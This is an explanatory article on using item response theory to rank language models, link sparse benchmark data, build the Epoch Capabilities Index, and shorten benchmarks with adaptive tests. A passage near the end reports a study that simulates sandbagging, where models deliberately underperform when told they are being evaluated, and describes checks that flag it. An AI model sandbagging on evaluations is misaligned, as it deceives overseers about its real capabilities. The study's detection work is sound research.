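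Whether the discount is fair depends on what the floor represents. Li and colleagues warn that for language models it may reflect memorised answers or a habit of choosing certain options, rather than random guessing. Lee and Jo add that a guessing parameter can reflect an asymmetry in the item's curve that is unrelated to guessing.

### When a reversal is likely

We can compare two models using only the items that one solved and the other missed, because the rest add the same amount to both sums. Suppose Models A and B disagree on 100 items of a 1,000-item benchmark. A solves 52 of them and B solves 48, so A's accuracy is 0.4 percentage points higher. Under 2PL, B overtakes A if the average discrimination of B's 48 items is more than 8.3% higher than that of A's 52. If the split were 70 to 30, B's items would need an average discrimination more than 2.3 times as high.

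A 2PL ranking can easily reverse near-ties in accuracy, but it rarely reverses a big lead unless the leading model's successes fall mostly on low-discrimination items. Discriminations vary a lot in practice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted 2PL to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. They also rejected the hypothesis of equal discriminations on all eight.

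### How much do real rankings change?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much the rankings differ. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave 79 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy and item response ability ranked the models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9999. Li and colleagues, using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, found that switching from accuracy to ability moved 23% of models more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

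The two results conflict mostly because the studies used different item response formulas. Zhang and colleagues used 1PL, and they point out that the near-perfect agreement follows from the method. The agreement is presumably slightly below 1 because their fitting procedure stops once the estimates have nearly settled. Li and colleagues used 3PL, which can rank models in a different order than accuracy does. We therefore can't infer from Zhang and colleagues' result how often 2PL or 3PL would reorder the same 79 models.

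Zhang and colleagues used ability for a different reason. They wanted to know whether models recall local cultural knowledge more easily in the local language, which meant comparing the gap between languages on cultural questions with the gap on general ones. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so a gap of five percentage points may not mean the same thing in both. On the ability scale, they could subtract one gap from the other. After this adjustment, the local language had an advantage in 98% of model-language combinations, although English often gave better raw results. A 1PL scale can be useful for such comparisons even when it doesn't change the ranking.

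A move of ten places is also a smaller shift when more models are ranked. Ten places is an eighth of a list of 79 models, but only about a quarter of one percent of the roughly 4,200 models Li and colleagues had on GSM8K. Their version of GSM8K had 1,306 items, so only 1,307 accuracy scores were possible, and on average more than three models must share each one. Any method that breaks these ties will change the ranks of many models. If the models were spread evenly over 80 percentage points of accuracy, ten places would correspond to 0.2 points, while a model with 60% accuracy on that many items has a standard error of 1.4 points.

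The counts of models that moved more than ten places are also hard to reconcile with other results from the same study. Two models with 85.3% accuracy on HellaSwag rank 347th and 3,074th by ability, so at least one of them must have moved more than 1,300 places. On WinoGrande, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and ability is 0.86, which for about 5,200 models corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about 800 places. The correlations are probably a better guide than the counts to how much the two rankings differ.

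### Do the moves exceed estimation error?

Li and colleagues also split each benchmark's items at random into two halves, ranked the models on each half, and measured the agreement. They repeated this ten times. If the accuracy and ability rankings agree about as well as the accuracy rankings from the two halves, the choice of method affects the ranking no more than the random choice of questions does.

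| Benchmark | Accuracy with ability | Accuracy, half with half | Ability, half with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.97 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| HellaSwag | 0.96 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| ARC | 0.91 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| WinoGrande | 0.86 | 0.943 | 0.981 |

On GSM8K, the changes in rank look no larger than that kind of luck would produce, but on HellaSwag, ARC (a science test) and WinoGrande they look clearly larger. The comparison is rough, but half a benchmark gives a noisier ranking than the whole, so if anything it should understate how much the method matters. On several benchmarks, then, 3PL ability seems to measure something systematically different from accuracy. The difference could arise because 3PL ability is a better measure of skill, or because it includes errors in the item parameters that affect both halves.

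Ability rankings agree better than accuracy rankings between halves of all five benchmarks. Some of that improvement follows from the method itself, because weighting by discrimination favours items whose results correlate with the rest of the test. Ability rankings also agree better between some different tests of related skills. The correlation between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics part of MMLU is 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738 for ability. Between college and high-school chemistry, it rises from 0.439 to 0.904. This suggests that the reordering reflects real differences between the models, but not necessarily differences in chemistry, since weights that favour a general ability could make rankings from almost any two tests more alike. Comparing chemistry with an unrelated subject would help to separate the two explanations.

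*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares 1PL and 2PL on judgements of models' safety. The discriminations range from 0.27 to 8.11 and 2PL fits better, but the two sets of abilities have a correlation of 0.977. The paper concludes that the rankings are robust to the choice between 1PL and 2PL. That is reasonable for the broad order, but models with similar abilities could still swap places.

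### Evidence from a human exam

Lacourly and colleagues tested the same issue on a much larger complete matrix, the answers of 63,498 students to the 75 items of a Chilean university admission exam in mathematics. They checked a condition that many people would expect a fair score to meet. Suppose one student solves at least as many items as another, and each student's solved items are listed from hardest to easiest. If the first student's item is at least as hard as the second's at every position, and harder at one or more, the first student should get the higher score.

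Under 2PL, 97.7% of the students outranked at least one other student who had done better by this standard. The lower-ranked student had sometimes solved up to 12 more items. One student with 50 right answers had an ability of about 1.7 and outranked 231 others who had also solved 50 items, but harder ones. The lowest ability among those 231 was 1.22.

The 97.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds, for much the same reason as the ten-place counts. Each student is compared with tens of thousands of others, so at least one reversal is likely. In the score groups that Lacourly and colleagues report, the average ability gap in these reversals is between 0.10 and 0.16, probably less than the standard error of a 75-item exam. The largest gaps, up to 0.85, are harder to dismiss. The study is of students, but the reversals come from the 2PL sum, which works the same way for language models.

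### Should discrimination decide an item's weight?

An item has high discrimination if success on it is strongly correlated with success on the rest of the test among the models in the study. That can be a good reason to give it more weight. An item with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues argue that weighting by discrimination could make a benchmark more valid by reducing the influence of such items. But a good item on an unusual topic can also have low discrimination.

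Suppose a benchmark includes 50 coding items and 50 history items so that the two subjects count equally. If the coding items each have a discrimination of 1.5 and the history items 0.5, coding gets 75% of the total weight.

| | Coding items solved | History items solved | Accuracy | Sum of discriminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 30 | 70% | 75 |
| Model Y | 30 | 45 | 75% | 67.5 |

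Y leads on accuracy, but X leads on ability, which weights coding three times as heavily as history. Those weights come from the answers of the models in the study, not from anyone's judgment about which subject matters more, so another group of models might produce different ones.

According to *Power Analysis for the Wald, LR, Score, and Gradient Tests*, PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, used 1PL-type formulas in 2012 and moved to 2PL-type ones in 2015, but only for items that the simpler formula fitted poorly. In two groups of its mathematics items, the discriminations range from 0.59 to 2.30, so one item can count almost four times as much as another.

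Robitzsch (2022), in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, found that 2PL fitted the 2009 results better than 1PL in mathematics, reading and science. But *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* argues that the choice of model needs a justification based on content as well as fit, because 1PL's equal weights may match the test's intended content better than the weights 2PL derives from the answers. The same argument applies to a benchmark whose makers planned its mix of topics carefully. It is weaker for a benchmark assembled from whatever questions were available, because equal weights then don't reflect a plan either.

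The estimated weights also contain errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups, picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one group, and estimated those items' discriminations again in the other. Without priors on the item parameters, the items kept on average 28% of their discrimination on one safety benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. A ranking that uses weights estimated without priors therefore gives too much weight to items whose high discrimination was largely luck.

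One compromise is to estimate a separate ability for each subject and then average the abilities with weights chosen in advance. Discrimination then affects how much an item counts within its subject, but not how much coding counts relative to history. However, each estimate is based on fewer items. If a benchmark has sound items and a deliberate mix of topics, accuracy is easier to defend as the main ranking. Fitting 2PL is still worthwhile, because when a model's rank differs greatly between the two methods, the items responsible may be faulty or come from a single topic.

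## How can models that took different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Average accuracy can mislead when some models took harder tests than others, as is common in published results. Developers test new models on new benchmarks and stop running old ones, so two models released a few years apart may have no test in common. They can still be compared using models that took several of the tests, because those models' scores show how much harder one test is than another.

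### Linking two tests through a third model

Suppose Model A scores 80% on an easy test and Model B scores 60% on a hard one. These two numbers alone can't tell us which model is better. Now add Model C, which took both tests:

| | Easy test (log-odds) | Hard test (log-odds) | Average of tests taken | Ability relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% (1.39) | – | 80% | −0.81 |
| Model B | – | 60% (0.41) | 60% | 0.41 |
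| Model C | 90% (2.20) | 50% (0) | 70% | 0 |

If both tests have a slope of 1, the gap between two models' log-odds on the same test equals the gap between their abilities, as under 1PL. On the easy test, C is about 0.8 above A. On the hard test, B is about 0.4 above C. So B is about 1.2 above A, although A has the higher raw score, and the averages rank the three models in reverse order of ability.

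C's two scores also show that the hard test is 2.2 units harder than the easy one. We can therefore predict the missing scores as about 31% for A on the hard test and about 93% for B on the easy one.

The comparison between A and B depends entirely on C. Suppose C had seen some of the easy test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 80%. With that score, A and C would be level, and B's lead over A would be 0.4 instead of 1.2. With many linking models, one distorted score matters much less.

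A single linking model also isn't enough to compare the tests' slopes, which requires at least two models of different ability that took both tests. If those two models differ by 1 in log-odds on the easy test and by 2 on the hard one, the hard test is twice as steep, and B's lead over C shrinks to 0.2 in the easy test's units. If no chain of shared tests connects two groups of models, the groups have separate scales.

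### How badly do averages fail on sparse data?

In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated this problem with systems whose true abilities were known. In one set of simulations, ten systems attempted ten items, with 100 tries at each. Kang varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of item difficulties from 0.5 to 5 units, then compared the estimated rankings with the true ranking.

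Ranking systems by their average scores worked well when the data was complete. The average ranking's Spearman correlation with the true ranking fell to its lowest value, 0.24, when 70% of the data was missing, the difficulties spanned 5 units, and some systems had faced mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones. When the gaps were random, this correlation never fell below 0.77. A 2PL ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.993 or higher throughout.

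The 2PL result is a best case, because Kang generated the data from the 2PL formula and acknowledges that this favours methods that model difficulty. With 100 tries per cell, the data also had little noise. The failure of averages is more general, since it requires only that tests differ in difficulty and that models take different tests. Each system had results on at least two items, and each item had results from at least three systems. Without such overlap, the 2PL method could not have put the systems on one scale.

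### From single questions to whole benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to real results. Its data has only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the possible scores are missing, more than in any of Kang's simulations. The gaps are not random, because recent models mostly take recent, harder tests.

The paper gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

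σ(α(C − D)).

This looks like 2PL, but the unit is a whole benchmark instead of an item. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, and the fit uses only the share that a model got right. Ho et al. chose this because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. The slope therefore means something slightly different from an item's discrimination. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others, and shallower when their difficulty varies widely.

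The researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores and fitted the rest by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores. They added a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit placed GPT-4 at 1.60, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The differences between actual and predicted scores, called residuals, show how much a single number leaves out. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the residuals followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted,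 and several Claude models scored lower.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works now

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began as the same method with a different scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index still uses the logistic curve, but a Bayesian model now produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is the mean of its plausible capability values, and the published 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the reasons for the change were better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

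The fit treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves that cover only the range from 0 to 1. The mean μ is the score that the logistic curve predicts, and the standard deviation is

2s√(μ(1 − μ)),

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If s is 0.1, scores typically vary by 10 points around a prediction of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. Each benchmark has its own s, so an erratic benchmark counts for less. In the least-squares version, every score had the same weight.

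A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Once it qualifies, its other scores count too, including those near 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI sets the scale's zero and unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible solution. These two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The same two anchors convert Rosetta Stone scores to ECI points, at about 24 points per unit. GPT-4's Rosetta Stone score of 1.60 becomes 125, close to the 126 that the index later gave it.

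Epoch AI illustrates the slope by comparing WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. In the table below, the first two rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two come from applying the formula to the rounded slopes.

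| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is the better test for telling a model at 140 from one at 150, but it hardly separates 169 from 174. We can put a rough number on this by dividing the noise in a score by the steepness of the curve at that point, which gives the uncertainty in ECI from one score:

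2s/(α√(μ(1 − μ))).

If s is 0.1 for both benchmarks, a WeirdML score measures the ECI of a model near 145 to within about 5 points, and an ARC-AGI score measures it to within about 2. For a model at 174, the margins are about 9 and 19 points. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI is therefore very informative for a short time and then nearly useless, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

Epoch AI models benchmark scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so it replaces scores of 100% with 99.9%. A score's effect on the estimated capability depends on its log-odds, which are 6.9 at 99.9% but would be 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the choice of cutoff therefore affects the results. It matters most for the leading models, which are the most likely to get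 perfect scores.

### The latest values

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The table below gives intervals for earlier models from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which predates the Bayesian fit.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
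| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

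GPT-5.1's interval is about 2 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is over 6 and LLaMA-7B's is almost 18. The widths differ partly because some models are farther from the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the data leaves the true gap between those two uncertain by 5%, a model 20 points above GPT-5 gets about 1 point of extra uncertainty. Thin data also widens the intervals, as it does for Qwen3-Max, which has an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

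The top three models in the table are within 1.4 points of each other, and their intervals overlap almost completely. With the Bayesian version, one can compare two models more directly by counting how often one is ahead of the other across the plausible solutions. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability on this measure that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

A model's ECI can change without new results for that model because each update fits all the data together, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 150.0 in September and 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page in mid-November. That page gives the best score of any model as 173, a point below the record announced a few days earlier. The new method accounts for some of the change since September, although Bogaart and colleagues put its average effect at only about 1 point for models stronger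 than GPT-4. Values from different dates can therefore differ by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Does one number hide specialisation?

Two models with the same ECI can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to see how much a single scale leaves out. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

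The first component captured about half the variation. It gave positive weight to every leading benchmark on the list, from science questions to programming, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the article calls this component "Claudiness".

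Half the variation is a lot for one number to explain, but two models with similar ECIs can still differ considerably on a particular task. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores from similar results, which probably made the common pattern look a little stronger. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period with sparse data show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A single scale therefore probably works better for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one than for comparing two released in the same month.

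The first component may be strong because models have one underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once, since customers want them all. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations and sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second. If the deep explanation is right, a high ECI is good evidence that a model will do well on tasks no benchmark covers. It is much weaker evidence if developers have to work on each ability separately.

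Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI interprets a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 to mean that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices need only two benchmarks in the field with scores between 5% and 95%, so they can be based on very little data.

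A more ambitious option is to estimate several abilities at once. With four, the expected score becomes

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where each benchmark has its own weights a and a threshold d. A four-axis Bayesian version of the index separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single axis does. It also includes human test-takers, who often find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, the reverse of the pattern for many models. No single scale can represent both.

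But the extra axes need more data than exists. The four-axis version has only about 6% of the possible scores, and many combinations of abilities and weights explain them equally well. Narrowing these to one set of axes required added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The profiles are useful for spotting a model's strengths, but they depend more on assumptions than the single index does.

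### How hard are the hardest benchmarks?

A benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate until some models do reasonably well on it. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new test. The log-odds are −3.9, so the difficulty is about 169 if the slope is 0.2 and about 189 if it is 0.1. We can't tell which slope is right from one low score, and several scores near zero help little more, because both curves are almost flat there.

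*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this and suggests that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The Bayesian fit handles the problem better because it assumes that slopes are broadly similar across benchmarks and reports a wide range where the data are weak, but it can't supply the missing information.

A new test usually has little effect on models' ECIs while all of them score near zero on it, because such scores barely distinguish better models from worse ones. The effect can be larger when one model makes the first real progress. If a model's score on the new test rises from 2% to 10%, its log-odds rise by 1.7, which corresponds to 8 ECI points at a slope of 0.2 and 17 at a slope of 0.1. The model's scores on other benchmarks limit how far its ECI can move, but less so if those benchmarks are close to saturated.

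Improvements in models can resolve the uncertainty quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was one of the most difficult benchmarks in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 32% for GPT-5.2 on the second version of the test, and the best score of any model is 100%. With scores across the whole range, the curve is much easier to fit.

### Scores from different setups

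The index combines scores from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. In the Rosetta Stone data, the external evaluations generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools or retry a failed step, and a better one can raise the score without any change to the model. The prompt and the amount of computation also affect the score.

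If such differences are random, the noise term s can account for them, and they mostly widen the intervals. A consistent advantage, such as one developer always testing its models with more computation than others use, is a bigger problem because the fit cannot separate it from capability.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Linking can correct for a model having taken only hard tests, because other models' scores show how hard those tests are, but it can't correct for a developer leaving out results it dislikes. Suppose a model has four equally informative scores that individually would place it at 156, 155, 154 and 147. Together they suggest an ECI of 153, but without the last one they suggest 155.

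Epoch AI replies that it and independent leaderboards report their test results whether or not a model does well. This should reduce the bias, though probably less for models with few independent scores. It doesn't correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates scores no matter who runs the tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

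### Is every point the same size?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the statistical model, this means that gaining ten points multiplies a language model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever its starting score.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) objects that these equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve puts scores of 27% and 50% one unit apart, and scores of 50% and 88% two units apart. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores just as well and give different distances. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

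Suppose we replaced ECI with a number that doubled with every 10-point increase in ECI. The models would stay in the same order, and their predicted scores would stay the same if we adjusted the curves to match, but steady progress on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one. We can't determine from the benchmark scores alone which scale describes capability better.

Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect small gaps, not the broad picture. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of ECI. The more serious worry is that benchmark makers design their tests around current models. If new tests covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, progress could be slowing while scores continued to climb. The fit can distinguish this from real progress only under the assumption that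 all benchmarks have the same curve apart from position and steepness.

The objection matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. That comparison requires ECI points to be the same size before and after that date. Even if they are, detecting an acceleration is difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method reported one 38% of the time on average.

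Epoch AI agrees that other quantities need not rise in step with the index. When the index launched, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Time horizons also accelerated in 2024, which Epoch AI treats as consistent with its own finding. Lewis replies that both measures could be distorted in the same way, because both depend on tests designed for the models of the time.

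## Can a few well-chosen questions replace a whole benchmark?

Running a large benchmark takes time and money. Many of the answers are predictable, because strong models solve nearly all the easy items and weak models miss nearly all the hard ones. Researchers who have fitted an item response model to earlier results can use its parameters to pick the items whose answers are hardest to predict for a particular language model.

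### How much one answer is worth

An item's information measures how much its answer narrows down a model's ability. Under 2PL it is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of a right answer at that ability. The formula comes from the slope of the log-likelihood. One answer adds a(y − P) to that slope, and the information is the variance of this contribution. When P is close to 0 or 1, the contribution hardly varies, so the answer adds little.

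Here is the information for a model with an ability of 0:

| Difficulty | Chance right, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | Chance right, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.10 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.2% | 0.010 |

When a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, doubling the question's discrimination quadruples the information it provides. When the difficulty is three units above the model's ability, the question with higher discrimination provides less information, because the model is almost certain to get it wrong.

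Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

1/√(ΣI).

A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 11.1. If each item has a discrimination of a = 1, that takes 45 items at the model's own level or 246 items three units harder. If a = 2, it takes 12 items at the model's level or about 1,130 three units harder. These counts assume the item parameters are known exactly, but the parameters are estimates with their own errors.

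### An adaptive test, step by step

An adaptive test starts with a provisional estimate of a model's ability, gives the model the most informative item at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. Suppose there are items at every half unit of difficulty, all with discrimination a = 2, and the prior on ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Step | Difficulty of the item | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
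|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The standard errors include the prior as one unit of information. After two right answers the test moves to harder items, and after the wrong answer the estimate comes back down.

The test can stop after a fixed number of items or once it reaches a chosen precision. Hofmann and colleagues tried the second rule on a model at different stages of its training, stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. That took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a test of fixed length would have been too long at some stages or too short at others.

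An adaptive test gives each model items near its own level, so a strong model and a weak one may both get about half their items right. Models therefore have to be compared by their estimated ability rather than by the percentage of items they get right.

### Fixed subsets

A simpler option than adaptive testing is to choose a subset of questions once and give it to every model. All the questions can then be run at the same time, whereas an adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question. The drawback is that the same few questions have to suit both weak and strong models.

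Two early methods that use item response theory to shorten benchmarks are tinyBenchmarks, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, and metabench, by Alex Kipnis and colleagues. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the two methods cut leaderboards to 1–3% of their items.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) describe how tinyBenchmarks and metabench work in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. tinyBenchmarks groups items with similar fitted parameters and picks one representative from each group. It weights each answer by the size of the group, so the representative of 300 items in a 1,000-item benchmark gets 30% of the weight. It also estimates the model's ability from the same answers, uses that estimate to predict the model's results on the unasked items, and combines the predictions with the weighted score. metabench divides the range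 of abilities into bins and picks the most informative item for each bin. It then predicts the full score from the answers with a regression.

### What is the short test for?

Studies of short tests have three goals that are easy to confuse: predicting the score on the full benchmark, recovering the ranking the full benchmark would give, and estimating ability.

Accurate score predictions can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models would score 70% and 72% on the full benchmark. Predictions of 71.5% and 70.5% are each only 1.5 points off but reverse the order, while predictions of 60% and 62% preserve it despite being ten points too low.

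Estimating ability can conflict with predicting the full score, because the full score includes the benchmark's faults. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 random items included 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while 100 adaptively chosen items included 0.01. Mislabelled items have low discrimination, so an adaptive test rarely selects them. Leaving them out helps measure ability, but a prediction of the full score has to account for them.

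An ability estimate can also miss what a benchmark was built to measure. Hofmann and colleagues first tried fitting a single ability across six benchmarks. One test model, Amber-6.7B, gave fewer truthful answers on TruthfulQA as training went on, but its estimated ability rose because the fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. Hofmann and colleagues therefore fitted each benchmark separately.

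### Estimating ability

Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method that uses 2PL and picks the most informative item at each step. They tested it on six models in training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each, using the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Li and colleagues, whose 3PL rankings came up earlier, also built an adaptive test.

Nobody knows a model's true ability, so the checks were indirect. One was whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. Another was how much the results fluctuated during training. This measure is the total size of the changes between successive versions of the model, divided by the net change from first to last. A steady climb gives about 1, and a value of 20 means the ups and downs total 20 times the net change.

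| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Ability from adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

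With the same number of items, the adaptive method beat accuracy on both measures. The middle row separates the effect of scoring by ability from the effect of choosing the items. With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability, while most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing the items. With 500 items, choosing the items barely changed rank distance.

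The fixed subsets had mixed results. With 100 items per benchmark, tinyBenchmarks had a rank distance of 9.8, much better than accuracy on randomly chosen items, but its fluctuation of 30.5 was worse. Lovish Madaan and colleagues had earlier criticised item response methods for this kind of instability. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in fixed subsets but not in their adaptive test.

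They also report that 50 adaptive items did better than accuracy on the full benchmark, with a rank distance of 8.8 against 9.1 and a fluctuation of 6.5 against 23.8. The full benchmark's high fluctuation is odd, because it should give a smoother curve than 500 random items, which scored 10.2. The fluctuation measure divides by the net change, so a few cases where a model barely improved could dominate the average. The rank distances are probably safer evidence, and they show only a small advantage over the full benchmark.

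A short ability test can also show whether a model's behaviour has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately alters its behaviour on a test, by telling models that their safety was being evaluated and that they should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, a 40-item test flagged 84% of the runs because the model's estimated ability had moved too far from its earlier value.

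When the instruction applied only to some items, estimated ability barely changed. In these runs, models often failed easy items but answered hard ones correctly, which is an improbable pattern. A check for such patterns flagged at least 90% of these runs, but also flagged 10% of normal models. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

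### Recovering a ranking

If the goal is a ranking, a model far ahead of its rivals needs few items, and two close models need many. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, built an adaptive test around this idea. It also handles scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's grade for an answer or the word overlap between a summary and a reference text. The expected score is

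μ = σ(θ − b),

and the variance of the score is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The information they use is μ(1 − μ)/k. This is the 1PL formula with a shared discrimination of 1/√k, so the procedure for choosing items stays the same.

After each answer, the method calculates the probability that one model is ahead of its neighbour in the ranking:

Φ((θ₁ − θ₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)),

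where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If two models are 0.5 apart and each has a standard error of 0.3, the probability is 88%. That is below the required 97.5%, so testing continues, preferably on the model that is cheaper to run. With standard errors of 0.15, the probability is 99% and the pair is settled. Pairs that remain unsettled when the budget runs out count as ties.

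Balkır and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of dataset and metric across five datasets. In each round, they estimated item difficulties from 17 models and ranked four others, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model.

| Method | Average Kendall's τ with the full ranking | Average τ for unfamiliar model families |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive items | 0.75 | 0.76 |
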